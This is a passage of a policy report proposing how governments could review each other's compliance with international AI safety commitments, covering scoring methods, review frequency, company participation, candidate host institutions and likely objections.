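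Reviewers can do the desk check by country, which gives them a fuller picture of each place, or by indicator, which is more consistent. Consistency helps avoid uneven scores like those the G7 Research Group gave France and Germany. Reviewers should also invite evidence from other governments. Australia, for example, could describe what help it got from the American authorities after OpenAI's model entered its Medicare portal.

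Video interviews cost little and are enough for a country without a frontier developer, where most of the evidence is laws and budgets. A visit is worth the money when the regulator and the company it oversees are both in the country, because reviewers can talk to the inspectors who handle the cases as well as the officials who speak for the ministry.

Officials from other countries or secretariat staff can write the draft. Officials learn from the work, and a government may take criticism from its peers more seriously, but staff write more consistent reports. Because few governments have AI experts to spare, it is probably best for staff to write the draft and for officials from two other countries to check it.

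The government then gets a fixed time, such as four weeks, to correct errors. If it still disagrees with a finding, the review needs a rule for settling the dispute. FATF changes a report only by consensus. For a different kind of report, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested that governments could change the text only by a two-thirds majority, and that any government could add a footnote of dissent. Under that rule, a country outvoted in a review could record its objection without removing the finding.

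Publishing the country reports together is better in this field because scores from six months apart may not be comparable. Publishing them one by one would, however, spread the work and give each country its own headlines. Reviewers should keep to the publication date even if a government hasn't replied.

Governments are more likely to carry out steps they chose themselves than steps reviewers prescribe, but they are also likely to choose easy ones. As a compromise, the reviewers can name the gaps that the plan must address, and the government can choose how to address them. Each step in the plan needs a date, a responsible office and the indicator it should change. Six months later, the government reports on the steps that are due, with supporting documents, and the secretariat publishes a list of missed dates.

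### How companies take part

Five of the eight KPIs concern companies, and companies hold much of the evidence. *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), proposes a body in which companies above a computing threshold would be full members with a third of the votes. Governments would divide the other two thirds according to how many of these companies each hosts, so the governments with the most to account for in a review would have the most votes.

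Reviews should examine how each government oversees the AI developers headquartered in its territory. Companies should answer questions, supply documents and correct factual errors in passages about them, but they should not vote on the findings. A vote would give them a reason to join and accept the rules, but it would also let them judge findings about themselves and their rivals. Reviewers should interview company staff and government officials separately, because each group may want to avoid embarrassing the other. If a company refuses to answer, the report on its home country should record the refusal.

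### How often to review

The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the size of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, task size grows three- to eightfold in a year, so a country's testing body could be adequate at one review and out of date by the next.

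A full visit to every country every year would keep pace better but overwork the reviewers. A workable compromise is a yearly desk check of all 20 countries and a visit to each every three years. That means about seven visits a year, which is within the range of six to nine reports that FATF manages. With five reviewers on each visit, the 20 countries would need to supply about 35 people a year, an average of fewer than two each.

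The secretariat should be able to reopen a score between review cycles when a government repeals a rule, closes a testing body or stops publishing its results.

Tying the reviews to the AI summits would be risky. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues thought holding summits every six to nine months might suit the pace of AI, but warned that this would be hard to maintain with heads of state attending. The gap between summits has since grown to a year. Officials can hold the reviews every year whether or not their leaders meet.

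### Four classes of gap

For each country and each indicator, reviewers can find the gap by working through four questions in order and stopping at the first "no".

| Question | Class if the answer is no | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Has the country promised anything on this subject? | No commitment | Make a promise, or explain in public why not |
| Has it taken a step, such as a law, a body or a budget? | Commitment without action | Pass the law or fund the body |
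| Does anything besides the country's own word show that the step is working in practice? | Action without evidence | Publish records, or show them to an auditor |
| Has the indicator reached its target, or is it on course to? | Evidence without effect | Change the step itself |

The order matters because the remedies differ. If a country's regulator publishes dozens of inspections a year but companies don't change their behavior, the country needs different inspections or stronger penalties, not more transparency.

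Some countries act without having made a commitment. A government might test frontier models regularly but have signed no statement about testing. Under the first question, it would be classed with governments that do nothing, so reviewers should add the note "acting without a commitment". The note is also useful because such a government could stop testing at any time without breaking a commitment.

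"Evidence without effect" is the hardest class to assign because it requires a baseline and enough time for a change to appear. If a law took effect last month, the right entry is "too early to tell".

### An invented example

Countries A, B and C are invented, and each hosts at least one frontier developer. In the table, the class "no action" is short for commitment without action, and "no gap" means four yes answers. For the five company KPIs, the fourth question is about the results of the country's own developers. The entry for "commitments in use" is the class that fits most of what the country has signed.

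| Indicator | A | B | C | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable framework | No effect | No gap | No effect | – |
| Independent testing | No gap | No effect | No action | C lags |
| External audit | No commitment | No commitment | No commitment | Shared gap |
| Median reporting delay | No action | No gap | No effect | A lags |
| Published remedy | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Shared gap |
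| Commitments in use | No gap | No effect | No effect | – |
| Testing body | No gap | No gap | No commitment | C lags |
| Developers examined | No gap | No gap | No commitment | C lags |

The entries are levels ranging from "no commitment" (lowest) to "no gap" (highest). In this example, a country lags if it is at least two levels below the median country, and a gap is shared if all three countries are at the same level below "no gap". A review of 20 countries could call a gap shared when three-quarters of them are at the same level.

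A country that lags on a commitment can copy one that has met it. Country A promised to have incidents reported quickly but has passed no law to require it, while Country B has a law that works. Reviewers can send A the text of B's law and ask when A will pass its own. Both countries have four indicators without a gap, so a simple count would rate them equally and hide this difference.

C lags on three indicators because it has no testing body. Setting one up might cost more than a country with a single developer can justify. C could instead ask A's institute to test the developer's models. That would close the gaps on independent testing and developers examined, and the reviewers could reasonably accept the remaining one.

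When all three countries share a gap, none can serve as a model for closing it. None has promised external audits, perhaps because each fears burdening its own developers while foreign rivals escape. That calls for a joint promise with one standard and one starting date. None publishes remedies either. All three make companies tell the regulator what they changed after an incident, but keep the reports confidential. Each country could fix this without the others by publishing yearly totals.

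Before reporting a shared gap, reviewers should check whether the indicator is the problem. If 20 countries fail the same test, the definition may be too strict, or reviewers may not be able to access the source.

Comparing countries can reveal patterns that a single national report would miss. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 23 legal and policy provisions that create things such as safety institutes, testing toolkits and reporting cycles without imposing requirements on anyone. They make up nearly one in six of the provisions on evaluation and verification. Examples include Canada's plan to expand its safety institute and Singapore's proposal for a baseline set of safety tests. In a report on one country, each would look like progress. Reviewers would still need to read each country's other laws, because those may impose duties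 on developers.

### Proposals for an international review

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal, an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Governments would agree on minimum standards and write them into national law, for example by licensing frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. The organisation would then check whether each country has passed the law and whether the law achieves defined results, much as FATF does.

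Certified countries would penalize uncertified ones through trade by refusing products that contain their AI, and could also refuse to sell them chips. Adopting these restrictions could be a condition of a country's own certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, so each government waits for the others to act. Under this rule, the punishment would be automatic, and governments would need to make a political effort to avoid imposing it.

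Aviation already works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't. This is harder to do with software, which doesn't have to land anywhere as an aircraft does. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control and that the whole system could weaken if a few large markets left. They wanted governments to agree on the system's structure within six months of a summit. Three years later, the leaders who signed the Call for Control were still asking UN members to explore a new institution.

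SCSP's forum would sit under the G20, a group of large economies, and would need no treaty. National regulators would review each other, as they do in finance. SCSP expects companies and investors to pull back from a country with a poor review, though that threat would probably have little effect on the leading AI powers.

A more modest idea is to give the AI summits a permanent secretariat. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests it could carry work from one summit to the next and check whether companies are keeping their frontier safety commitments. Dennis and colleagues wanted the summits to become the main forum for tracking those commitments. Neither proposal specifies indicators or a scoring method, but a secretariat could adopt them later.

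### Whether a tracker of summit commitments exists

No public tracker of the summit commitments is running yet, but Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, has promised one. After the New Delhi summit, it said in *Building Momentum* that it would track what participants had agreed in London, Seoul, Paris and Delhi, and how far they had carried it out.

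On 6 July 2026 Partnership on AI (2026) announced a Global AI Progress Hub, which will open to the public in spring 2027, and a yearly report called *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*. The announcement says the hub "will begin to track" actions emerging from international summits. Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* says the hub will start with the organisation's own partners and cover summit outcomes as it expands, so it may not include summit commitments when it opens.

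Organisations will describe their own actions, progress and results in the hub, which makes it closer to a self-assessment than a review. The yearly report is meant to supply the independent judgement, with a working group of partners and outsiders guiding its method. Some of the companies that made the promises are also among the organisation's founders and partners, which creates a conflict of interest. The working group could reduce it by publishing its scoring rules before the first report, along with a log of every change a partner requests.

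Partnership on AI has done similar work. Its staff reviewed more than 150 documents to measure how well 13 model providers disclose the effects of their models, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). The review covered four practices, such as sharing usage data and reporting incidents. Tracking the promises that dozens of governments made at four summits is a much larger job.

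### Choosing a host

| Host | Members | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states | China accepts the UN as a forum | No power to review anyone, and no new money |
| OECD | Mostly wealthy countries | Staff, data and long experience of peer review | China doesn't regard it as legitimate |
| G7 | Seven large democracies and the EU | Can act quickly, and founded FATF | Too few countries, and an agenda that changes with the host |
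| Network of safety institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Can judge technical evidence | Its members would be reviewing themselves |

The UN Global Dialogue has the widest membership but the weakest mandate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits it to non-military AI and to two days a year. Two co-chairs write a summary, and the text gives the Dialogue no power to score or question a government. The UN must support it from existing resources and voluntary contributions. During the session that begins in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Dialogue.

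The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In the written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most others put safety first. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement in the co-chairs' summary: AI's promise for development, the divide between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list does not include testing frontier models. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no shared starting point on human rights in the national statements and judged access to AI the subject most likely to produce commitments.

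The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel writes one summary report a year that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in the first report because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Asking the panel to score countries would therefore be a mistake, but the brief it is preparing on how well different governance instruments work could help reviewers answer the question about effect.

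The main argument for the UN is who will attend. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) argues that the OECD and G7 can move faster on technical standards, but that only the UN brings everyone together and that 118 countries have no part in existing international initiatives. China also favours the UN. A report by the World Internet Conference, which has many Chinese members, calls for a UN-centred system (*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being*, 2025). However, China is building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries, none of them Western, have signed the agreement to establish it.

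The OECD would do the work best. It already runs the Hiroshima reporting framework and an incident monitor, but Dennis and colleagues note that China sees neither the OECD nor the G7 as a legitimate forum for global governance. The G7's record is mixed. It founded FATF in 1989 (Brookings, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, 2026), and FATF's standards now reach most of the world, though its membership is small. But the leaders' texts from the G7's Évian summit in June 2026 did not mention the Hiroshima framework, which the OECD had updated only weeks earlier.

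The safety institutes have the skills to run the review, but two of the KPIs measure the institutes themselves. Their network has also weakened since the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The institutes should lend experts to the review and leave the judgements to others.

The most practical answer is to divide the job. A group of willing governments could set up a small secretariat, use the OECD's questions where they fit, borrow experts from the institutes and present the reports at the UN Dialogue. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July that countries need not wait for all 193 members to agree before acting to protect children (Donmez, 2026), and the same argument applies here. The group could agree on its indicators in New York in May 2027 and publish its first reports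 a year later. The secretariat should not depend on the Dialogue for money or legal status, in case the Assembly lets the Dialogue lapse.

### The main objections

The United States and China may not take part in a review. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so a review without both countries would cover about a tenth of it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues that a treaty would need both to be effective. Without them, a review can still do more than a treaty, since reviewers can score an absent country from public documents and mark the report "desk check only". American companies also sell in countries that would take part, and those governments can ask them for evidence. But reviewers would need permission to interview American and Chinese regulators,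 who are the closest to the most capable models. The two countries' absence would greatly limit a review of severe risks, but would matter much less for a review of incident reporting or governments' own use of AI.

Governments may also use reviews to spare their friends and punish their rivals. Fixed questions, published evidence and the two-thirds rule would limit this. Reviewers should also come from countries that are neither close allies nor open rivals of the one under review, although few countries would qualify to review the United States or China.

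A government may also suspect foreign reviewers of looking for industrial secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to discover technological secrets. They propose leaving the inspection of companies to national regulators, so that the international body never handles the most sensitive material. Reviewers of AI commitments could similarly examine the regulator's files with trade secrets removed, but they would have to trust the regulator about whatever it removed.

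Poorer countries could end up paying for a system that mainly concerns rich ones. In Wang and Chen's report for China's Xinhua news agency, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026), Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel, said countries in the Global South generally lack capacity for technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) adds that AI governance meetings are concentrated in expensive cities that many participants from these countries can't afford to travel to.

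The review can avoid most of these costs by requiring less from countries that host no frontier developer. The five company KPIs and "developers examined" would not apply to them, which leaves two indicators and a video interview. Countries that want to do more could get help. Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would monitor companies for any government that asked, which would be cheaper than building an agency in every country. In aviation, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped Kyrgyzstan fix a serious safety problem that a 2016 audit had found.

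SCSP would have governments cover most of its forum's budget in proportion to their votes, so the countries with the most AI companies would pay the most. The companies would contribute the rest. A review that scores companies shouldn't take their money directly, but governments could collect it through a levy and pass it on, so that no company could threaten to stop paying after a bad report.
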